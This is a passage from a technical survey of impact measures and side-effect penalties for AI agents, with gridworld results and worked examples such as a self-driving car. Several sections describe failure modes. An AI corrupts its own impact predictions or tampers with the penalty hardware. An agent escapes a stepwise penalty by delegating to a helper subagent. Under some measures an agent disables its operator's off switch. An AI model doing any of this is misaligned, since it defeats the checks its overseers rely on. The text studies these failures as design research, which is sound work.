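The same thing happens if the designers respond to a failed switch by pressing it again. *Humans get different counterfactuals*, a post Armstrong and Levinstein refer to, describes this risk and a second one, that people will see something so improbable happen, decide all their models must be wrong, and behave erratically. Its remedy includes arranging beforehand that people are very likely not to ignore the failure and immediately try again. This can't work if the failure is itself very dangerous. Designers also shouldn't remove every reaction to the system's absence, since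 the comparison world should include reactions like that of the pharmacist who would check prescriptions herself if the hospital had no software.

Armstrong and Levinstein suggest making each AI indifferent to whether the others exist, because they worry that many systems could have a large impact together while each has a small one, as with the ten thousand traders. They call this a patch, and add that people stop patching when they run out of objections, which may happen before the system is safe. It would also be hard to patch for a competitor that nobody has heard of.

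### The agent's own predictions

The AI computes both probabilities itself. Poor prediction is partly an advantage, because an AI that can't foresee the chaotic effects of its actions will assign those effects nearly equal probabilities in both worlds. But an AI that doesn't know a solvent is poisonous will also expect no change in the number of poisonings, and will pour the solvent away without a penalty.

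As the AI learns more, its idea of a small impact may drift from the human one. It also has an incentive to corrupt its own predictions, since the penalty won't constrain an AI that predicts its impact will be low. Naiff and Goel think this incentive is stronger than the one to tamper with a reward signal, because a corrupted impact estimate helps the AI achieve goals in the real world.

Armstrong and Levinstein answer that an AI committed to low impact will make sure its later versions are also committed to it. They admit that this "does not feel fully reassuring". For example, if the penalty refers to the output of a particular piece of hardware, the AI can modify the hardware.

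### Effects that people want

An AI that cures a disease changes hospital statistics, insurance prices and many people's lives, all of which count as impact. Armstrong and Levinstein point out that there may be no λ at which the AI is both useful and low-impact, because if people learn that it has done anything at all, that could affect economic policy or the development of AI. They propose three ways to allow a wanted effect.

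One option is to leave the AI's message $O$ out of the penalty by comparing $P(v \mid X, O)$ with $P(v \mid \neg X, O)$. A random generator has to send messages when the AI is off, because otherwise $O$ would be impossible in the comparison world. The penalty still blocks other routes of influence, but the message can be as dangerous as any the AI could write.

Another approach is to condition on success. Suppose an AI recommends one of a thousand stocks, and a random choice replaces its recommendation if it is off. A year later, the owners announce whether the chosen stock did best, which a random choice would do one time in a thousand. The penalty compares only worlds with a successful announcement, so the AI can raise the chance of that announcement without penalty but must not change much else. This works well for the car, because human drivers nearly always deliver their passengers.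 It works much less well for a disease that nobody can cure, because the comparison world then depends on an almost impossible event.

The third method splits a task between two AIs. For example, Alice and Bob have to aim a laser at an asteroid heading for Earth. Alice outputs one coordinate and Bob the other, and each computes its impact as if the other were off. If the other were off, the laser would miss, so each AI computes that giving the right coordinate changes nothing. Since both give the right coordinate, the laser hits the asteroid. The method fails if the two can observe each other, because each would then have to act on an assumption it can see is false.

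Offsetting also becomes a problem again, because the comparison world diverges from the actual one at the beginning and, in the conveyor-belt example, contains a broken vase. Conditioning on success should help here, because if the owners announce in the evening that the vase is whole, it is whole in both worlds.

Vika proposes changing the task reward instead, so that the agent receives it only while the task stays done. The agent then has a reason to leave the vase alone and still has a reason to close the front door. Lindner and colleagues raise three objections. A reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also outweigh the penalty for harmful side effects, many tasks have no finished state, and an agent that keeps receiving reward has a reason to resist being switched off.

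### An agent that hands its work to a helper

Attainable utility and relative reachability measure what the agent itself could still do. Armstrong calls such penalties indexical, after words like "I" and "here" whose reference depends on the speaker. The twenty billion questions penalty is non-indexical because it measures facts, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, that are the same whoever changed them.

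*Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures*, one of his posts, shows how an agent can escape a stepwise penalty. The agent builds a helper that pursues the same reward, then takes the no-op at every step. The actual and baseline states are then identical, at least in a deterministic world, so every later penalty is zero. The helper can do anything, as long as it leaves the agent able to take the no-op.

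In the original lane example, with the no-op as reference, keeping the lane had a penalty of 17 at every step. Suppose the car can switch on a second autopilot that keeps it in the lane. Switching it on also has a penalty of 17, but only once. Over an endless trip with a discount factor of 0.9, the car then scores $10 - 17\lambda$, which is better than crashing as long as λ is below about 0.59. That limit is ten times higher than without the second autopilot. After the first step, the second autopilot can scrape parked cars without any penalty.

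Krakovna replied that a stepwise baseline needs rollouts anyway, and that rollouts penalize the agent for what the helper will do. In the lane example, this exactly cancels the advantage of switching on the helper. Driving with rollouts has a penalty of 1.7 per step, which adds up to 17 over the endless trip, and switching on the helper also has a penalty of 17. But Krakovna noted that on a winding road, the repeated penalties for steering can still make a helper worthwhile. Rollouts also add a penalty for the helper only if it affects some auxiliary goal. She thought designers could choose goals to ensure this, such as one that rewards any state other than the state before the helper existed.

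Armstrong answered that a penalty for building the helper is not enough. That penalty would have to exceed the penalty for every useful thing the agent could do instead, and a capable helper could keep the auxiliary values almost unchanged.

The scope of the argument depends on both the baseline and the measure. The table combines the results in this post with his results for the inaction baseline, from *Subagents and impact measures*.

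| Measure | Stepwise baseline without rollouts | Inaction baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Twenty billion questions | The helper removes the penalty | The helper makes no difference |
| Attainable utility | The helper removes the penalty | The helper largely defeats it |
| Relative reachability | The helper removes the penalty | The penalty keeps most of its purpose |

With the inaction baseline, a helper lets the agent become more powerful than an indexical penalty would allow, but it doesn't let the agent become weaker than the penalty would allow. A helper undermines attainable utility most, because that penalty was supposed to limit the agent's power. Relative reachability requires the agent to keep its options, and a helper doesn't change that. A comparison with a world that never had the system belongs in the top right of the table, since that world contains no helper either.

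### Paying to lose an option

Armstrong's second argument concerns agents that accept a loss to restrict their own later choices. He calls this behaviour dynamic inconsistency. In *Dynamic inconsistency of the inaction and initial state baseline*, a robot earns a reward for reaching a blue button, and reaching a red button is the only auxiliary goal. Walking past the red button makes that goal easier and then harder again, and the attainable utility penalty applies to both changes.

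Suppose the discount factor is 0.9 and the auxiliary reward is 1. The robot starts seven squares from the red button, passes one square from it and ends seven squares away. The value of the auxiliary goal rises from 0.48 to 0.9 and falls back to 0.48, so the penalties add up to 0.84. If the robot first disables its ability to reach the red button, it incurs a single penalty of 0.48 and no further penalty when it walks past. It therefore disables that ability, even though it was not going to press the button.

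The example covers attainable utility with all three baselines (stepwise, inaction and starting state). Armstrong's *Why is the impact penalty time-inconsistent?* (2020) traces the problem to the measure, which assumes that the agent will act as well as possible for each auxiliary goal, so the penalty depends on which actions the agent has. Relative reachability should have the same problem, because it also takes a maximum over policies.

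A penalty that depends only on states is an ordinary reward function and gives the agent no reason to restrict its actions. Armstrong calls such an agent only "kinda" consistent. Removing the action "go south" is nearly the same as moving to a state where going south has no effect, so the result depends partly on how one describes the change.

The probabilistic penalty depends on neither the agent's abilities nor the state alone. On the morning of the election, Alice has a 50% chance of winning in both worlds, so the penalty is zero. If the AI recalculates that evening, after she has won, her probability of winning is 1 given $X$ and what the AI now knows, but still 0.5 given $\neg X$ alone. The penalty jumps to 0.5, which gives the AI a reason to overturn the result. The designers therefore have to make the AI judge its whole plan by the probabilities from before it started, and keep to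 that judgement as news comes in.

### Implementations since 2021

As of late 2026, nobody appears to have implemented the probabilistic penalty that Lindner and colleagues suggested in 2021. Overman and Bayati, for example, cite Armstrong and Levinstein only as background.

The most closely related working method comes from research on recommender systems, which choose what people see online. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) wanted to stop such a system from changing users' tastes to make them easier to satisfy. Tastes also change without the system, so they compare users' tastes with those the same users would have developed under random recommendations, which approximates a world with no recommender. The penalty is the expected difference between how much the chosen items appeal to users after the system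 has influenced their tastes and how much the same items would have appealed to them under random recommendations. A neural network trained on past clicks predicts how tastes shift.

In tests on simulated users, a recommender trained for long-term engagement did 35% worse by the paper's measure than one that optimized only for the next click, which did 40% worse than one trained with the penalty. The reference, a random feed, needs no null action, and its definition doesn't depend on the recommender's abilities. But a random feed may change people in ways that having no feed would not.

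## Penalties that need no alternative course of action

All the references so far, from the no-op to the world without the system, describe something that did not happen, and someone has to specify them. Other measures use only the agent's actual state and what it can still do from there. If one of these worked, an engineer would not need to find a safe null action for a fast-moving car.

### Keeping a way back

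The simplest such measure is whether the agent can still return to where it started. A robot that learns by trial and error has to begin each attempt from roughly the same position, and usually a person puts it there. *Leave no Trace* (Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues, 2017) used this measure to save that labor by training two policies together. A forward policy attempts the task, and a reset policy earns reward for returning the robot to its starting condition, which for a walking robot means standing upright.

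Before the robot carries out an action from the forward policy, the program looks up the reset policy's Q-value for it. The action goes ahead only if

$$Q_{\text{reset}}(s,a) > Q_{\min}$$

Otherwise the reset policy takes over. If a successful return earns 1 and a failed one earns 0, this Q-value is the probability of getting back. The rule is a fixed limit with no λ, so no task reward can outweigh it.

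The designer does not have to specify a null action, because the robot learns a reset policy that is in effect its fallback. The designer still needs to supply a starting condition worth returning to and a task that, unlike making an omelette, allows a return from at least one of its best-rewarded states.

In a small gridworld, raising $Q_{\min}$ from 0 to 0.4 cut the number of manual resets by 78%. In a simulated puck-pushing task, the method eventually earned the same reward as ordinary training with half the manual resets, and a simulated running robot near a cliff needed about a tenth as many manual resets. But the reset policy's estimates are poor in states it has never seen, so it can miss a dangerous state early in training. Eysenbach and colleagues give a car colliding at high speed as an example of an irreversible state, and a real car can't go through many such collisions in training.

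The effect of a penalty for losing the starting state depends on what counts as the same state. A moving car burns fuel and wears its tires, so it can never restore the exact state it left. If the penalty requires an exact match, it is at its maximum whatever the car does and can't influence the car's behavior. The same thing happened by accident on the sushi belt, where the agent can't restore the original arrangement even by pushing the dish off the belt. A reward for reversibility therefore stays at zero, and the agent leaves the dish alone. On AXRP, Krakovna called this an artifact of the gridworld, since such a reward would normally give the agent a reason to take the sushi.

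Suppose the designer counts only position, speed and damage. With a discount of 0.999 per second, the starting state has a reachability of 0.55 when the car is ten minutes from home, so an uneventful trip gets almost half the penalty of a wreck. Without discounting, the trip gets no penalty, but a single scratched door brings the penalty to its maximum, as with the vases. Penalizing each irreversible step, instead of the loss of the starting state, makes a second accident add to the penalty, but a broken egg still adds as much as a burned-down kitchen.

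### Undoing a tool call

Several papers from 2026 grade reversibility more finely, for language-model agents that act by calling software tools. *POLAR* (2026) scores each call between 0 and 1. An action with an exact inverse scores $w$, the weight listed for it in a database of tools. If another action can compensate for it but not exactly undo it, the score is $w(1-\ell)$, where $\ell$ is the share lost. A refund with a deadline keeps its score only until the deadline passes. An action that permanently uses something up, or has an effect outside the system, scores zero.

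With a weight of 1, cancelling a flight for a fee that counts as a 20% loss would score 0.8. A confirmation email would score 0 if the database lists it as an outside effect. A gate with a threshold of 0.5 would therefore allow the cancellation but block the confirmation email.

*Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions* (2026) measures the cost of undoing an action when its results are uncertain. The optimistic figure is the lowest cost at which an attempt to undo the action might succeed. If no acceptable budget guarantees success, an agent can refer the decision to a human. *Revisable by Design* (2026) separates the agent's own context, which a program can always cut back to an earlier point, from changes to the outside world, which it often can't undo.

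Instead of a no-op, these schemes require information about which actions undo which others. Providing it is realistic for a booking system with a few dozen functions, and *Can You Undo It?* (2026) proposes that developers declare it for each tool in a shared registry. The paper classifies calls made in existing benchmarks but does not rerun the agents with the scheme in force, so its results don't show how much harm the classes would prevent or how much useful work they would block.

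### Changes in the agent's own power

AUP measures what the agent could achieve. Turner has also described a conceptual version without a specific formula, in which the agent earns its task reward minus a penalty for how much its actions change its power. An agent that makes paperclips would then improve its production a little, but would not build many factories or copy itself. The reasoning is that agents with almost any goal do better with more power, so catastrophes tend to come from agents that acquire it. Turner (2022) proves part of this in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, which shows that in a range of environments, most reward functions have an optimal policy that keeps the agent running and its options open.

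One way to apply this without a no-op is to define the agent's power as the average value it can attain across many goals, and to compare its power just before and just after each action. Suppose the car in the lane example enters the bend with attainable values of 10 and 8 for its two auxiliary goals, so its power is 9. The table also gives the undiscounted penalty for an irreversible step.

| Action | Charge for an irreversible step | Change in average value |
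|---|---|---|
| Keep lane | 0 | 0 |
| Brake | 0 | 0.5 |
| Scrape the hedge | 1 | 3.5 |
| Release the controls | 1 | 8.5 |

Neither measure penalizes normal driving, although the car's position changes all the time. They do penalize the crash, which received no penalty when it was compared with the no-op. The change in power also gives the hedge a much smaller penalty than the wreck.

Comparing with the state one step earlier can penalize the agent for changes that someone else makes to its power. Suppose staying switched on is an auxiliary goal worth 10 and an operator reaches for the switch. If the agent lets her press it, the value drops from 10 to 0 and the penalty is 10. If the agent disables the switch, the value stays at 10 and the penalty is zero. AUP with a starting-state baseline has the same fault. Using inaction as the reference would penalize the agent for disabling the switch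 instead.

The conceptual version avoids this only through the words "its actions". Separating the agent's share of a change from the operator's requires specifying what would have happened if the agent had acted differently, which is again a reference. A designer could remove the reason to resist shutdown by penalizing only gains in power. But then neither the hedge nor the crash would be penalized, so the penalty would guard against takeovers but not against broken vases.

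### Remaining able to do other tasks

Turner's thesis also treats side effects as a game in which the human tells the AI its real objective only later. Until then, the AI should do well on average over the objectives it might be given. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) starts from a similar idea. A broken vase matters because someone may later want the agent to put flowers in it, so it wouldn't matter in a room that nobody would ever use again.

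They therefore reward the agent for staying able to do whatever comes next:

$$r_{\text{aux}}(s) = \beta\, D(s) \sum_i F(i)\, V_i^*(s), \qquad V_i^*(s) = \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma^{N_i(s)}\big]$$

Future task $i$ is to reach a particular goal state, $F(i)$ is its probability, and $N_i(s)$ is the number of steps the agent would need to get there from $s$. They make every state equally likely to be the goal. The weight $\beta$ scales the bonus, as λ scales a penalty. $D(s)$ is 1 if the current task ends in $s$ and $1-\gamma$ otherwise, because they interpret $1-\gamma$ as the chance that the task ends at any given step. Staying in a state forever is worth $(1-\gamma)(1+\gamma+\gamma^2+\dots) = 1$ times its value, the same as ending there. The agent therefore gains nothing by ending its task early, whereas it could gain by doing so when the reference was an average over actions.

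In the earlier example of the room with two vases, if we ignore discounting, the sum is 1 while both vases are whole, 0.5 after the robot breaks one, and 0.25 after it breaks both. The sum makes the same distinctions as relative reachability without using a baseline state. A reward for reversibility is the special case in which the only possible future task is to restore the starting state.

This approach also works well for the car. If its two auxiliary goals are treated as equally likely future tasks, with γ = 0.9, keeping the lane earns $1 + 0.9\beta$, braking $0.8 + 0.85\beta$, scraping the hedge $0.9 + 0.55\beta$ and letting go $0.05\beta$. Keeping the lane ranks first at every positive β, whereas with the no-op as the baseline it ranked first at almost no value of λ.

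### The price of dropping the reference

The bonus doesn't distinguish between options that the agent destroys and options that disappear by themselves. Krakovna and colleagues show the consequence in a world with two states. $x_0$ can be read as "the sushi is on the belt" and $x_1$ as "the customer has eaten it". If the agent does nothing, the world moves from $x_0$ to $x_1$ and can't return. The agent can also keep the world in $x_0$.

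With equally likely future tasks and γ = 0.9, letting the customer eat adds $\gamma\beta F(1) = 0.45\beta$ to the agent's total, because only the task with goal $x_1$ is then achievable. Stopping him adds $\gamma\beta\,(F(0) + \gamma F(1)) = 0.855\beta$, because both tasks remain achievable. In general, the agent interferes whenever $F(0) > (1-\gamma)F(1)$. At γ = 0.9, a designer who wanted to remove this incentive by changing the task probabilities would have to make the task that needs an empty plate at least ten times as likely as the one that needs the sushi.

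Their remedy is to bring a baseline policy back. While the agent works, a simulated reference agent follows the baseline policy from the starting state for the same number of steps and arrives in some state $s'$. Both then set out for the future goal, and whichever gets there first has to wait for the other:

$$V_i^*(s,s') = \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma^{\max(N_i(s),\,N_i(s'))}\big]$$

A task that the reference agent can't do earns the real agent no bonus. On the belt, the reference agent lets the customer eat, so preserving the sushi earns no bonus. Stopping him now adds $0.405\beta$, while letting him eat still adds $0.45\beta$. In general, no policy in a deterministic world can earn a larger bonus than the baseline policy, because the maximum is never smaller than $N_i(s')$. The incentives in such worlds are exactly those of relative reachability.

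The proof fails when chance is involved. Suppose a person enters the room one time in ten and knocks over the vase. The agent shouldn't stop her when she comes, and it shouldn't break the vase itself when she doesn't. To get both right, it has to compare with what would have happened on that occasion, not with an average. This is possible in a simulator, where one can reuse the same random numbers for both agents, but not in a real room.

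Krakovna and colleagues tested the bonus with and without a baseline. Sushi is the world with the belt and the customer. In Vase, the shortest path leads through a vase, and in Box, the agent has to push a box aside without wedging it in a corner. In the last two worlds, the agent collects two or three coins, which vanish when it takes them, and may trap boxes against walls on the way. The figures show the average number of interferences (Sushi) or side effects (the other worlds) per episode.

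| Agent | Sushi | Vase | Box | Two coins | Three coins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Reversibility only | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks, no baseline | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Future tasks, with baseline | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Future tasks, no baseline, neural network | 0.64 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |
| Future tasks, with baseline, neural network | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

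The exact method ran out of memory with three coins, so the only three-coin results come from a small neural network that estimates the value of many goals at once.

This is the most direct evidence on whether a designer can drop the baseline without making the agent behave worse. In the four worlds where nothing moves unless the agent moves it, the versions with and without a baseline have identical scores. On the belt, the version without a baseline took the customer's food every time. So a designer can safely drop the baseline where only the agent causes change, but a car always has other things moving around it. An agent that tries to keep its future routes open has a reason to stop other drivers from taking the last parking space.

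If the software takes over at speed and the baseline policy is the no-op, the reference car is again wrecked. In a deterministic world, the bonus for each task is the smaller of the two cars' values, so all four actions earn the same bonus, $0.05\beta$. The baseline policy could instead be a fallback such as a controlled stop. Krakovna and colleagues note that switching an agent off is hard to express as a policy in environments without a no-op, and they leave the choice of baseline to later work. All of their test environments had an action for staying put.

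### When nothing can be undone

Strictly speaking, every action in the real world is irreversible, and so is inaction. A robot that stands still for a minute warms the air slightly, and nothing it does afterwards will return every molecule to its earlier position. A penalty on irreversible steps would therefore penalize the no-op as much as burning down a building.

In such a world, an agent can keep its options open even though it can never return to an earlier state. The vase is whole in countless different states, and a robot can stay among them without visiting any of them twice. In the quiet room at the start, the vase goal was worth 10 while the vase was whole and 1 once it was broken, however the air had drifted. The gridworld results partly support this. In the Box and coin worlds, finishing the task always rules out a return to the start, so the reversibility bonus gave the agent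 no reason to avoid damage. That agent caused as much damage as one with no bonus, while the exact future-task agents caused none. But standing still was reversible in both worlds, so they don't test the extreme case where even that is irreversible.

The reply depends on the choice of goals. If every goal is one exact state of the world, as in the formula above, a robot in a chaotic environment has almost no chance of reaching any of them, and the bonus is near zero with or without the vase. If the goals are random preferences over details, most will concern the positions of air molecules. Turner answers that a change in power shows up even when the goals are pointless. That seems right for the car, because a working car can rearrange more air than a wreck can. It's harder to believe for the vase, which is of little use for moving air, so someone has to include goals about vases to protect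 it.

### What people have already arranged

Krakovna told AXRP that an impact measure probably can't be useful without taking human preferences into account. In an example from Stuart Armstrong, a robot knocks a bucket of water into a swimming pool. Whether this matters depends on whether the water in the bucket was special to anyone.

The state of the room may hold some of this information. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, point out that a robot usually arrives in a place where people have been acting for some time. An intact vase in the middle of a busy room suggests that they have been walking around it. Suppose Alice would break the vase on half her crossings if she didn't care about it, and on one in a hundred if she did. If the vase is intact after one crossing, the odds favor her caring about it by only two to one, but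 after five crossings they favor it by about thirty to one.

Their method does this for all features of the room at once. It assumes that Alice's reward is a weighted sum of features, $\theta \cdot f(s)$, and that she usually picks the better action but chooses almost at random when little is at stake. It then looks for the weights that make the observed state $s_0$ most likely, adding up every past that could have led there:

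$$\theta^* = \arg\max_\theta\; \ln \sum_{\text{pasts}} p(\text{past}, s_0 \mid \theta)$$

The robot acts on a mixture of this inferred reward and the one its designers wrote down. The table shows which agents behaved as intended in five small worlds.

| Agent | Vase | Toy train | Apples | Batteries | Distant vase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated reward only | no | no | no | no | no |
| Penalty for any change from the start | yes | no | no | no | yes |
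| Relative reachability, inaction baseline | yes | yes | no | no | yes |
| Inferred preferences | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |

The toy train is the closest example here to the moving car. It runs around a track, so its position changes whatever the robot does, and an agent penalized for every change from the starting state immediately breaks the train to keep it in one place. The agent with inferred preferences puts no weight on the train's position, since no particular position helps to explain $s_0$, but it does notice that nobody has broken the train. In the battery world, the train stops unless someone gives it a battery, and the stated reward doesn't account for this. Both penalties count using up a battery as damage. The agent with inferred preferences sees that one battery is gone and the train is still running, so it delivers the next one.

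The method fails on the distant vase if the robot knows that Alice's route never came near it. The intact vase is then no evidence that she cares about it, so the robot walks through it. If the robot doesn't know where she started, it considers routes that would have broken the vase, and so avoids the vase.

Instead of a no-op, the robot needs to know how the world works, which features to look at, how people choose and roughly how long they have been acting. Some of this can be slightly wrong. When Shah and colleagues had the robot assume that Alice had been acting for longer than she had, it still learned what to leave alone. But it harvested fewer apples, because it inferred that someone with that much time would have put more than two in the basket if she had wanted many. Shah and colleagues gave the robot the dynamics and hand-written features, and called those assumptions unrealistic.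 The method also misses whatever people value but didn't bring about, such as oxygen in the atmosphere.

For a car in a bend, this approach has an advantage over counting actions. If only a tenth of the possible steering commands keep the car on the road, an indifferent driver who picks commands at random gets through three bends one time in a thousand. An undamaged car is therefore strong evidence that its driver wanted to stay on the road. This evidence is strong because most commands take the car off the road, which is also why the average was a poor reference.

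### What others can still do

The future-task bonus counts only what the agent itself could do later. A robot that locks a toolshed and keeps the key loses no options by that, though everyone else does. Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, reward the agent for what others can still achieve. When its task ends in state $s'$, it receives

$$\alpha_1\, r_1(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\alpha_2 \sum_V P(V)\,V(s')$$

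Here $r_1$ is the agent's own reward, and each $V$ is one possible estimate of how well other people or machines could do from $s'$. The "caring coefficients" $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ weight the agent's interests and those of the others, respectively. At earlier steps, only the first term applies.

In a gridworld modeled on Minecraft, two agents each need the only key to a factory to finish a job. A variant of the formula for agents that work at the same time shares reward at every step. Returning the key lowers the first agent's total by 1 and raises the second agent's from −123 to −33, so the first agent returns it once $\alpha_2$ exceeds 1/90, or about 0.011. When $\alpha_2$ exceeds 1, the first agent lets the second go first, which raises the second agent's total by 8 and lowers the first agent's by the same amount.

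Such an agent needs no baseline to leave the dish on the sushi belt alone, as long as the customer's wish to eat it outweighs any use that others have for it. But the agent can interfere in new ways. In another of their gridworlds, the shortest path runs through a garden whose owner loses 20 points whenever someone crosses it. With a coefficient of 1 for the owner, the agent walks around the garden. With a coefficient of 10, it gives up 50 points to build a fence, and a third agent has to take the long way too, which few people would call low impact.

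To get closer to a penalty on harm, Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues replace $V(s')$ with the smaller of $V(s')$ and $V(s_0)$. The agent then gets no reward for making others better off than they were in the starting state, $s_0$. But this makes the starting state a reference point again, so the agent is again penalized for losses it didn't cause.

This method replaces the no-op with knowledge of what other people want and can do, but Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues do not say how to obtain that knowledge. They mention that different people's rewards may not be on comparable scales. In the main version, an agent that expects a bad final score can put it off by never finishing. They prove that the agent will finish if every step gives it a negative reward and later rewards are not discounted. The proof doesn't cover the car, because the car earns a reward of 1 for each step in its lane.

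An agent can also harm others without damaging any object. *Epistemic Side Effects* (Klassen, Alizadeh Alamdari and McIlraith, 2023) studies how an agent's actions affect other people's knowledge and beliefs. For example, if a robot tidies away a set of keys, their owner may look for them in the wrong place. The paper extends an existing method to some of these cases but leaves most of the problem open.

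In *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025), Tong and colleagues also combine concern for others with a penalty on side effects. They keep the stepwise no-op as the reference, rejecting the starting state because of the interference problem.
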